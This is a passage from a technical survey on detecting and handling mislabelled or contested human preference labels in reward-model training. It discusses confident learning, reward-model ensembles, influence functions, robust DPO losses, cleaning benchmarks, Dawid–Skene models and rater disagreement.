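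An answer labelled "bad" with a probability of 0.85 for "good" therefore counts as a mislabelled "good" answer. An answer labelled "acceptable" with 0.70 for "good" and 0.25 for "acceptable" isn't counted at all, because 0.70 is low for a good answer, even though "good" is the most probable category. Judging each probability by what is usual for its category protects against models that are overconfident about one category, for instance because most labels belong to it.

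| Given label | Probably bad | Probably acceptable | Probably good | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 120 | 24 | 6 | 50 |
| acceptable | 18 | 270 | 12 | 200 |
| good | 2 | 38 | 160 | 100 |

Scaling each row up to the full number of labels gives an estimate that about 150 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The largest group is 57 "good" labels that should be "acceptable". Of an estimated 539 answers that are really "acceptable", raters called 11% "good" and 6% "bad". The simplest version of the method flags the 100 counted answers whose label and probable category differ. Other versions flag 150 answers, choosing those whose labels fit the predictions worst.

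The method assumes that mistakes depend only on the true category, so every "acceptable" answer has the same 11% chance of being called "good". This is unlikely under the threshold model, because an answer just below the threshold for "good" is much easier to misplace than one in the middle of its category. Many of the 57 suspects would be borderline answers that a careful rater could put in either category. When Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews, they avoided this problem by leaving out reviews with two or four stars, because these are hard to tell from one- and five-star reviews and would have made the method look more effective than it is.

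In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% of the labels at random. The method found 86% of the wrong labels, but a third of the labels it flagged were correct. Removing the flagged photographs before training still raised a network's accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. On ImageNet, a larger collection with its original labels, people checked 500 flagged images and found a problem with 58% of them, including some that fitted two classes.

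The method flagged a one-star Amazon review that reads "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b". The model averaged over the review's words and short word sequences, and missed the sarcasm. Removing the flagged reviews raised accuracy from 84.4% to 90.1% after long training, but the researchers had filled about a quarter of the training set with reviews that all versions of the method had flagged. They estimated that fewer than 4% of the labels in the original data are wrong, so the gain there would probably be much smaller.

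### Reward models that outvote the rater

For comparisons, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. All ten models had the same data in a different order. The researchers then averaged the margin by which the chosen answer beat the rejected one:

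$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{m=1}^{10} \big( r_m(\text{chosen}) - r_m(\text{rejected}) \big)$$

The average margin is negative for about 25% of the comparisons, meaning that the models on average score the answers in the opposite order to the label they were trained on. An average near zero suggests that the two answers are about equally good. For example, the average margin was 0.003 between two replies to a request for a running routine that both only asked what kind of running or programme the user wanted. Refusing to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher on average than giving it out.

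This works if most labels are right and the wrong ones follow no pattern that a model could learn. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation data. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins.

They also trained separate reward models on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved them. This is weaker evidence of mistakes than it seems, because a model trained on labels selected for contradicting the general pattern will learn the opposite pattern, whether those labels are mistakes or a minority's sincere judgements.

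With category labels, developers could compare an answer's average score with the thresholds. An answer labelled "bad" would be suspect if its average score were above the threshold for "good", and much less suspect if the score were just above the threshold for "acceptable".

### Influence on a trusted set

If developers have a small set of labels they trust, they can ask which training labels make the reward model worse on that set. Retraining the model once without each label would take thousands of runs. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate the answer from a single trained model:

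$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell(d)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(d)$ gives the direction in which the loss for label $d$ rises fastest, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ gives the same direction for the loss on the trusted set. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how strongly the other labels constrain the parameters. If the two gradients point the same way after this adjustment, $I(d)$ is negative and learning the label also lowers the trusted loss. A positive $I(d)$ means the label is harmful because learning it raises the trusted loss. Removing a label from a dataset of $n$ changes the trusted loss by about $-I(d)/n$.

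The formula assumes a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have, so the evidence that it works for them comes from experiments. Min and colleagues took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer answer. Their trusted set contained comparisons in which a short answer was better. The formula ranked a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspect than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they flipped labels to favour flattery instead, the figure was 71%. Detectors that used the model's own uncertainty, or an item's distance from the trusted examples, scored about 60%.

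Fifty trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With a trusted set from HelpSteer2, the 80% fell to 62%.

The researchers also applied the method to the original labels and had people check the results.

| Sample | Label wrong | Tie | Label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious comparisons | 47 | 15 | 38 |
| 100 random comparisons | 13 | 18 | 69 |

Whoever chooses the trusted set decides what counts as a mistake. Min and colleagues also simulated an expert and a non-expert who weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. They used influence scores to move the non-expert's weights towards the expert's, and the two then agreed on more labels. But the non-expert had applied its original weights consistently and without error, so the same scores would flag a real rater whose values differ from the developer's.

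### Labels that a network learns late

A network usually learns patterns shared by many examples before it memorises exceptions. A wrong label therefore tends to have a high loss for most of training, even if its loss is low at the end. Suppose the predicted probability of a label is 0.05 in each of the first three passes over the data and 0.95 in the fourth. The final loss is 0.05, but the average loss is 2.26.

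Developers can flag labels with a high average loss or leave them out during training. Co-Teaching, a 2018 method, trains two networks together, and each learns from the examples on which the other has a low loss. In Northcutt and colleagues' tests with 40% wrong labels, it reached 62.9% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for ordinary training and 86.7% for confident learning. The comparison comes from the developers of confident learning, although they used Co-Teaching's official code.

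It also matters when the loss is measured. On the Amazon reviews, accuracy without cleaning rose to 86.3% after 20 passes and fell to 84.4% after 50, as the model began to fit the noise. Measuring the loss only at the end of training would miss wrong labels that the model had already memorised.

### Hard, rare and biased judgements

Detectors based on agreement cannot tell a mistake from a correct but unusual judgement. Suppose 15% of raters prefer blunt answers and the rest prefer polite ones. A model trained on all of them predicts "polite" almost every time, so the blunt raters' labels have low margins and a high loss, even if those raters are consistent. Labels on rare topics also look suspicious, because the model has few related examples to learn from.

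The opposite error is harder to notice. If 60% of raters pick a longer answer over a more accurate one, the model learns to prefer longer answers, and the detector flags the correct labels from the other 40%. *DynaCF* (2026) describes how superficial differences between answers can correlate with the labels and become part of the reward. An ensemble doesn't help if all its members were trained on the same labels. A trusted set can help, but only with biases its makers anticipated.

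*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning flags in CIFAR-10 don't match those that people recognise, even though the right label for a photograph is rarely in doubt. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF also differ widely. Min and colleagues estimate 13% for the helpfulness data from a random sample, Wang and colleagues' ten models disagree with about 25% of labels, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. These figures depend at least as much on the detection method and its treatment of near-ties as on the raters.

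### Delete, flip, reweight or ask again

Whether to flip or delete flagged labels depends on what share of them are wrong. Flipping all of Min and colleagues' 100 most suspicious labels would correct 47 of them and turn 38 correct labels into errors. Deleting them would remove the 47 errors along with 38 correct labels, a loss that matters little in a large dataset unless those labels come from a group whose views are already rare.

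With three or more categories, flipping a label also requires choosing a new category. Confident learning suggests one, but it is safer to widen the label to allow more than one category. A reward model with ordinal regression can learn from the label "acceptable or good" by using the probability that either category is correct, so training no longer pushes the score toward one of them over the other.

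Reweighting keeps the label but gives it less weight in training. DynaCF rewrites the chosen answer without changing its meaning and measures how much the reward changes. If a change in style alone shifts the margin or reverses the preference, DynaCF lowers the comparison's weight. This targets learned biases that a vote among similar models would miss, but only if the rewriting varies the feature behind the bias.

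Asking again is the only option that adds information about the rater. Detectors are also most clearly useful for choosing which labels to ask about, because checking the 100 most suspicious labels finds 47 errors, compared with 13 in 100 random labels. A developer with the budget for 1,000 second opinions should use most of them on suspicious labels and some on random labels to estimate how many errors the detector misses.

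### A loss for a known flip rate

Developers can also leave every label in place and correct the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss and defines an answer's reward in the same way as KTO. If raters' choices are flipped with a known probability $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss is

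$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\, L(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\, L(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The second loss in the numerator is the one the comparison would have had with the opposite label. In the earlier example, A has a reward one point higher than B. With a flip rate of 10%, the losses are:

| Recorded choice | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
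|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| B | 1.31 | 1.44 |

If A is the true choice and 10% of the records list B, the robust loss averages about 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss without flipped labels. The correction works only on average. A single wrong label shifts the rewards slightly more than it would under the ordinary loss, so the method needs many similar comparisons for the errors to cancel out.

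*Provably Robust DPO* contrasts its robust loss with label smoothing, which replaces each choice with a soft label such as 0.9. Smoothing is biased because it pulls the difference in reward towards 2.2 even when a careful rater would choose A every time. However, the robust loss keeps falling at a steady rate as that difference grows, so a network that can memorise its data can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its rewards without limit.

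Developers rarely know the error rate $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real rates between 5% and 20%, but estimates for HH-RLHF reach 39%. At 50%, the denominator is zero because the labels contain no information.

For category labels, a table of rates takes the place of $\varepsilon$. In a correction that Patrini and colleagues proposed for neural classifiers in 2017, the model predicts the true category and the table converts this into a prediction of the recorded label:

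$$P(\text{recorded } k) = \sum_j P(\text{recorded } k \mid \text{true } j)\; P(\text{true } j)$$

Confident learning can supply the table. By the estimates above, 3% of truly good answers are labeled "bad", so the predicted probability of that label never falls below 0.03 and the loss on it never exceeds about 3.5, whereas the loss in ordinary ordinal regression has no upper limit. Once a model that uses the table is confident that an answer is good, a mistaken "bad" label barely affects the score. But the logistic error in ordinal regression already allows for borderline mistakes, so a table that also includes them would correct for them twice.

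### Random flips and errors that depend on the item

Because nobody knows the true labels in real data, researchers often add errors themselves. They usually pick a fixed share of the comparisons at random and swap the winner and the loser in each, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes.

Randomly swapping labels does little damage to a reward model's accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment on HH-RLHF in which swaps shrank the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers much more than they reduced accuracy. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the gap for one model, and halving it for a larger model took 33%. The Bradley–Terry model explains why accuracy holds up. If 90% of careful raters would choose A and 20% of the labels are swapped, 74% of the records still favour A. The best-fitting difference in reward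 falls from 2.2 to 1.05, but A still gets the higher reward. Afsharrad and colleagues' reward models were similarly resistant to moderate noise.

Errors that depend on the item are more harmful than errors that don't, even at the same rate. Suppose the more accurate answer should always win. It is the shorter answer in 100 comparisons and the longer one in another 100, and 20% of the 200 labels are wrong.

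| | Random errors | Errors that favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer wins when shorter | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Accurate answer wins when longer | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Learned weight for accuracy | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| Learned weight for length | 0 | 1.16 |

With random errors, the reward model gives length no weight. When the errors favour longer answers, it gives length about two thirds as much weight as accuracy, and a policy trained on it would learn to write longer answers for no good reason. An ensemble could still find the errors in this example, because the accurate answer wins most comparisons in both groups. If the accurate answer won only 40 of the 100 comparisons in which it is shorter, the ensemble would flag those 40 correct labels.

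Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) support the same conclusion. When flips depended on the answers' features and those features had a skewed distribution, ordinary DPO learned the wrong relative weights. The paper's method, which gives suspicious comparisons less weight, reduced the angle between learned and true weights only from 0.591 to 0.566. When 40% of the labels were flipped, no method recovered the true weights. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the flip rate varies from item to item, but those rates have to be estimated from the same unreliable labels.

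Most real labeling errors probably depend on the item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which human comparisons of a simulated robot hand contradicted the task's built-in reward in 55% and 60% of pairs. The paper calls this noise, but purely random errors would contradict the reward in at most 50% of pairs. A rate of 60% suggests that the raters were judging something other than what the reward measures, in which case robust losses and deletion are the wrong remedies.

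#### Effects on the trained system

Added label noise also harms trained policies. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, with up to 30% of the labels flipped. Ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. Label smoothing and the robust loss slowed the decline, but performance still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates.

Correcting the reward model can improve the reinforcement learning that follows. *CleanRM* (2026) compares policies trained with ordinary and noise-corrected reward models on the same dataset. With SelectiveRM, one of the existing correction methods it tests, an 8-billion-parameter model's safety scores rose from 0.665 to 0.727, from 0.287 to 0.432 and from 0.595 to 0.661 on three tests. These scores measure only safety, so a policy that refused more requests might also do well on them. Wang and colleagues found that harmlessness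 improved significantly after they corrected suspicious labels, and that helpfulness improved less.

### Does cleaning real data help?

The broadest test on real labels is PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li (2025) present in *Clean First, Align Later*. It compares 13 ways of cleaning four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (where GPT-4 supplied the ratings), PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. After each cleaning, they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average score for seven of the methods. "Majority vote" flags a label when more than half of six public reward models contradict it. "Own ensemble" uses eight models trained on the dataset itself, much like Wang and colleagues' ensemble of ten.

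| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Own ensemble, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Own ensemble, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o as judge, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
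| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Deleting by majority vote is the only one of the 13 methods that improves the score on all four datasets. Across all methods and datasets, cleaning raises the score in 22 of 52 cases and lowers it in 30. Deleting beats flipping in 16 of 20 direct comparisons.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. When Yeh and Li varied the share of HH-RLHF that their own ensemble deleted, the score moved between 5.93 and 6.33 with no clear trend. That range is wider than the gain from majority voting on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The gains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are much larger and also appeared with all four of the other language models tested. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, those models improved in only three of eight cases. Cleaning by majority vote therefore seems to help reliably on some datasets and hardly at all on others.

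The evaluation also somewhat favours the winning method, because majority voting keeps the comparisons that reward models agree with, and another reward model then scores the result. GPT-4o, a partly independent judge, rated the answers after majority-vote cleaning as good as or better than the originals in 65% to 77% of cases. These percentages count ties as successes, so two equally good models would also score above 50%.

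The gains do not necessarily come from removing wrong labels. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and found many greetings, vague questions and requests that left out necessary information. In PRISM, raters' scores for a reply to "Hello" also varied widely. Flipping the label can't repair such an item, because neither answer is better. The last row of the table supports this explanation, because that method ignores the labels and keeps only 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of HH-RLHF, yet beats the full dataset on three of the four.

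In the same benchmark, the robust loss from *Provably Robust DPO* scored lower than ordinary DPO on every dataset when neither used cleaned data, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. Deleting data by majority vote improved the robust loss's score on every dataset, but never to the level of ordinary DPO on uncleaned data. The robust loss may have been run with poor settings, but these results give developers little reason to prefer a robust loss to deletion.

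Almost all of this evidence comes from comparisons. The closest thing to a test on category labels is the benchmark's run with KTO, which learns from "good" and "bad" labels on single answers. Majority-vote cleaning changed its scores by +0.36, +0.03, −0.46 and +0.07, an average of zero. One possible reason is that KTO's loss already gives very little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. However, the original data were all comparisons, so the "good" and "bad" labels presumably came from winners and losers. Raters who judge answers one at a time make other mistakes, such as gradually shifting their thresholds, and the benchmark can't show whether any of its detectors would find those.

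It also can't show how many correct labels each method deleted, because nobody knows which labels are correct. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. If a small group of raters consistently prefers blunt answers, a vote among six reward models could delete most of that group's labels while the average score goes up.

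## When raters disagree, is one of them wrong?

For a long time, the standard answer was yes. Researchers who need labelled text usually have several people label each item, then keep a single "gold" label, most often the majority's. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, trace this habit to early language-processing tasks such as parsing sentences, which researchers assumed had one correct solution that an expert could supply. The habit carried over to preference data, where it's less clear that a correct answer exists. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* acknowledges that preferences are subjective, but it still treats every label flagged by an automatic detector as noise.

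### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene developed the best-known method built on this view in 1979, for cases in which several doctors assess the same patient. It assumes that every item has one true category, which nobody observes. For each rater, it estimates a *confusion table*, which gives the probability of each label for items of each true category. Confident learning estimates only one such table for a whole dataset. Separate tables let the Dawid–Skene model account for a strict rater who calls half of all good answers "acceptable" but never calls a bad answer "good". A "good" from that rater is strong evidence in the answer's favor, while an "acceptable" is only weak evidence against it.

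If the analyst knew the true categories, filling in the tables would only take counting. If the analyst knew the tables, Bayes' rule would give the true categories. The method starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps until the numbers stop changing:

1. Using the current estimate of the true categories, count how often each rater gives each label to items of each category.
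2. Using these tables, recompute the probability of each true category for every item:

$$P(\text{true } j \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_j \prod_i P(\text{rater } i \text{ gives label } \ell_i \mid \text{true } j)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the estimated share of items in category $j$, and $\ell_i$ is the label from rater $i$.

Suppose three raters label 100 answers "good" or "bad". When raters 1 and 2 split, each of them says "good" half the time.

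| Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| both "good" | good | 24 |
| both "good" | bad | 16 |
| split | good | 10 |
| split | bad | 10 |
| both "bad" | good | 16 |
| both "bad" | bad | 24 |

By majority vote, 50 answers are good. Raters 1 and 2 each called 45 of those "good", and rater 3 called 34 of them "good". The figures for bad answers mirror these, so in the first tables the raters are correct 90%, 90% and 68% of the time.

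In the second step, if raters 1 and 2 called an answer "good" and rater 3 called it "bad", the two products are $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.32$ for "good" and $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.68$ for "bad", so the answer is good with a probability of 97%. When raters 1 and 2 disagree, rater 3 decides the majority, but the model now gives rater 3's label only a 68% probability of being correct. Recounting with these probabilities lowers rater 3's estimated accuracy to 62%, and further rounds lower it to 60%, compared with 89% for the other two raters and 50% for random guessing.

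Suppose that raters 1 and 2 judge answers by accuracy, and each mislabels 10 of the 100. Rater 3 judges by courtesy and makes no mistakes. If the two standards agree on 60 answers, this can produce exactly the table above. The model then rates rater 3 as the least reliable, even though rater 3 is the only one who made no mistakes, because it treats the standard shared by the majority as the truth. A careless rater who judged by accuracy but was wrong 40% of the time could produce the same table, so no method that uses only these labels can distinguish the two cases.

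### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied what raters disagree about. They used individual judgements from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers. They counted a pair as *diverging* if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

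The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the raters may have disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How to read an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
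| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot should claim to be able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error, but their evidence shows only that most contested pairs contain a difference on which two careful people could reasonably disagree. They inferred the causes by reading the answers and didn't ask the raters. Two answers often differ in length, so a misclick on such a pair could easily end up under "length". The table has no row for a rater's slip. Its last row covers mistakes in the answers, which raters may have missed or weighed differently. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation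 errors, but the table doesn't measure that.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzes MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair. The results support the same conclusion but also have more than one possible explanation. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so hiring experts doesn't produce a single gold label. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The groups may have different values, but two unanimous groups would also contradict each other on about 9% of pairs if every rater independently picked the wrong winner 18% of the time.

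The choice of group didn't change a ranking of six chatbots, because the disagreements averaged out. Jha estimates an 86% chance that a ranking of ten would have changed. Jha didn't train a reward model, but the choice of group may affect one more than it affects a ranking, because a reward model learns from individual pairs.

### Reward models that pick a side

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar rewards when people are divided about them. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and on all the individual labels. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the answer it preferred.

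| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Raters diverge | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On MultiPref, the reward models are as decisive when raters disagree as when they agree, while on HelpSteer2 they are slightly less decisive when raters disagree. Training on all the labels lowers the probabilities for all pairs, rather than specifically for the contested ones. A small gap in reward predicted disagreement slightly worse than guessing.

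*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in a reward model, which predicted people's preferences less well when several answers to a prompt could be correct. Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had a single correct answer, but only 0.57 when several answers could be correct. Only 44 pairs had a prompt with a single correct answer, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

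Even a perfectly trained Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish an even split among raters from two answers that everyone considers equally good, because it gives the two answers equal rewards in both cases.

### Predicting how the labels will spread

One alternative is to predict the whole distribution of labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict what share of raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. To find contested pairs, they looked for answers likely to get both a 1 and a 5. This method ranked a randomly chosen contested pair above a randomly chosen agreed one 65% of the time, compared with 48% for Bradley–Terry. The model was slightly less accurate than Bradley–Terry at ordering answers, at 65.9% against 68.3%.

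Another version gives each answer a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which is large if people disagree about the answer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairwise comparisons can't determine both. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Category labels with two fixed thresholds solve the problem. If $q_1$ is the share of raters who call an answer at least "acceptable" and $q_2$ the share who call it "good", then

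$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r = t_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With thresholds at 4 and 7, the formula separates a safe answer from a divisive one:

| Bad | Acceptable | Good | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 7.0 | 5.7 |

The second answer has the higher mean, but a developer who wants to avoid bad answers might still prefer the first. The formula assumes that all raters use the same thresholds. If some raters are stricter than others, that difference also looks like disagreement about the answer.

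In the experiments, a small Llama model trained on MultiPref scored 73.2% on RewardBench without the category labels and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. But the labels came from another reward model or from language models used as judges. The gain may come mostly from what those models had already learned about quality, and it doesn't show how well the method would work with category labels from people.

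### One model per rater or group

A predicted distribution shows that raters will disagree but not who will give which rating. To predict an individual's rating, a model needs information about the rater. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.87 from the text alone and 0.88 when the model also had the rater's ID. With demographic data and survey answers, the error fell to 0.69. Each person had labelled only about 20 examples, which is probably why the ID didn't help.

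*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater in words instead. A language model reads some of the rater's past labels and writes a *value profile*, a short description of the values that would explain those labels. A second model reads the profile and predicts the rater's labels for new items.

The researchers measure the information in a profile by how much the profile lowers the prediction loss. If the loss is 1.00 with no information about the rater, 0.80 with the rater's past labels and 0.85 with the profile, the profile keeps 75% of the usable information. On the four large datasets they tested, the best profiles kept more than 70%. This percentage is a share of what the second model could use from the labels, so it doesn't mean a profile captures 70% of a person's values.

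Profiles were more informative than demographic data on every dataset that had both, except a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. Another advantage of profiles is that raters can read their own and object.

Sorting raters into groups worked well on some of the data. With only two rater profiles, the model kept 60% of the usable information on a toxic-language dataset and 51% on the opinion survey. Raters in two other datasets, on hate speech and moral judgements, didn't fit into groups as well. The results for chatbot preferences, the case closest to RLHF, were too noisy for firm conclusions because the dataset was small.

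### Several reward functions that vote

*Pairwise calibration*, a 2025 proposal, needs no information about individual raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with several weighted ones, each of which votes for the answer it scores higher. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the reward functions that prefer A should have 60% of the weight. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares:

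$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer the first answer and $\hat p$ the share of the votes it gets. Finding a perfect match is NP-hard even for a single prompt, but the researchers prove that an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires only a number of functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. They train the functions one at a time, fitting each to the error that the earlier ones leave.

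On four datasets, two to four functions matched the observed splits better than any single function that always votes for the majority's choice. This comparison somewhat favors the multiple functions, because on a 60/40 split a single vote for A has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 60% and have no error. The real advantage of separate functions is that developers can train a different chatbot on each one, so that each chatbot follows a coherent set of preferences.

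These functions needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. Half may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that nobody likes B best. But the splits would also be even if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, and then nobody would like A best. We therefore can't tell from the pairwise shares alone which groups exist.

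### Two people behind one set of answers

More informative questions can sometimes reveal each person's preferences. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) study two people who answer the same questions anonymously. Each question asks what would make two options equally attractive. For example, if a car with a range of 200 km costs €30,000, at what price would a car with a range of 400 km be equally attractive? The replies are €34,000 and €43,000, and the analyst doesn't know who gave which.

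Each such question leaves two ways of assigning the replies, so ten questions leave 1,024. Auriau and colleagues avoid this by choosing questions that settle the assignment as they go. Suppose earlier questions about range and another criterion have shown that a traveller values every extra kilometre equally, while a commuter values a kilometre above 200 km only a quarter as much as one below. The analyst now asks how much more each would pay for an extra 20 km:

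| Extra 20 km | One reply | Other reply |
|---|---|---|
| below 200 km | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| above 200 km | €500 | €1,000 |

The traveller's two replies must be equal, so both are €1,000. The commuter's must fall to a quarter, from €2,000 to €500. No other assignment fits. The test fails if both people give the same reply to one of the questions, or if the value of a kilometre falls by the same proportion for both. In those cases the analyst has to ask about other parts of the scale.

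A second type of question compares cars on either side of a breakpoint, where the slope of a value function may change. The answers extend what the analyst knows from one segment to the next. For two criteria with five segments each, the procedure needs information from nine of the 25 combinations of segments. The researchers prove that a finite number of questions is enough, though they don't give a total. They assume that replies contain no errors and that the value functions are additive, always increasing and made of straight segments with known breakpoints. They leave open how to handle more than two people or value functions with other shapes.

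An analyst who assumed one person gave all the replies would see a contradiction in every row of the table. Averaging the replies gives €1,500 and €750, which describes someone who values kilometres above 200 half as much as those below, and neither person does. Two value functions reproduce every reply exactly, and random slips would be very unlikely to fit two consistent functions over a long series of questions. Contradictions in pooled answers can therefore be evidence of two people who are each consistent.

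Category labels are less precise than exact prices, so they provide weaker evidence. The earlier conflicting labels of A, B and D could come from two people, one who labelled A and B and another who labelled D, but almost any three conflicting labels can be split this way. The two-person explanation becomes convincing only when two value functions fit many more labels than are needed to determine them.

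### Telling an error from a disagreement

Having raters label the same answers twice can distinguish the courtesy-minded rater from the careless one. If both label the 100 answers again, the courtesy-minded rater repeats every label, while the careless rater, who is right 60% of the time by chance, repeats only about 52% of them. It is therefore useful to check how often raters repeat their own labels before removing any for disagreeing with the majority.

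Some consistent raters are still wrong, and we can sometimes tell from the reasons they give. If the longer of two answers contains a false claim, a rater who prefers it "because it's correct" has made an error, but one who prefers it "because it explains more" hasn't. Reasons aren't fully reliable, since a rater may make one up afterwards, but they would have given Zhang and colleagues better evidence than guessing from the text. They are also worth keeping when a developer has to settle on one label. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority but records the dissenting opinions.

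Both checks depend on knowing which labels came from the same person, for which an anonymous ID is enough. Without IDs, an analyst can't see that one person gave all the labels that favour courtesy. Those labels look like scattered mistakes, and an automatic filter might delete them. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that many raters agreed poorly with the majority labels that were supposed to represent them. Five years later, Jha could use only two of four preference datasets, because in the third no two people had rated the same item and the fourth had been published without rater IDs.

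*Voices in a Crowd* (2024) finds groups of like-minded raters without using any personal data. It warns that developers could use such methods to find and delete minority views and improve a model's overall score.

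## How do category labels compare with the pairwise comparisons of standard RLHF?

A developer has to decide whether raters should label answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. The choice affects how much information each judgement provides, how long it takes, and what happens when a rater's standard shifts or judgements conflict. It may also affect how well the trained system performs.

### Information per judgement

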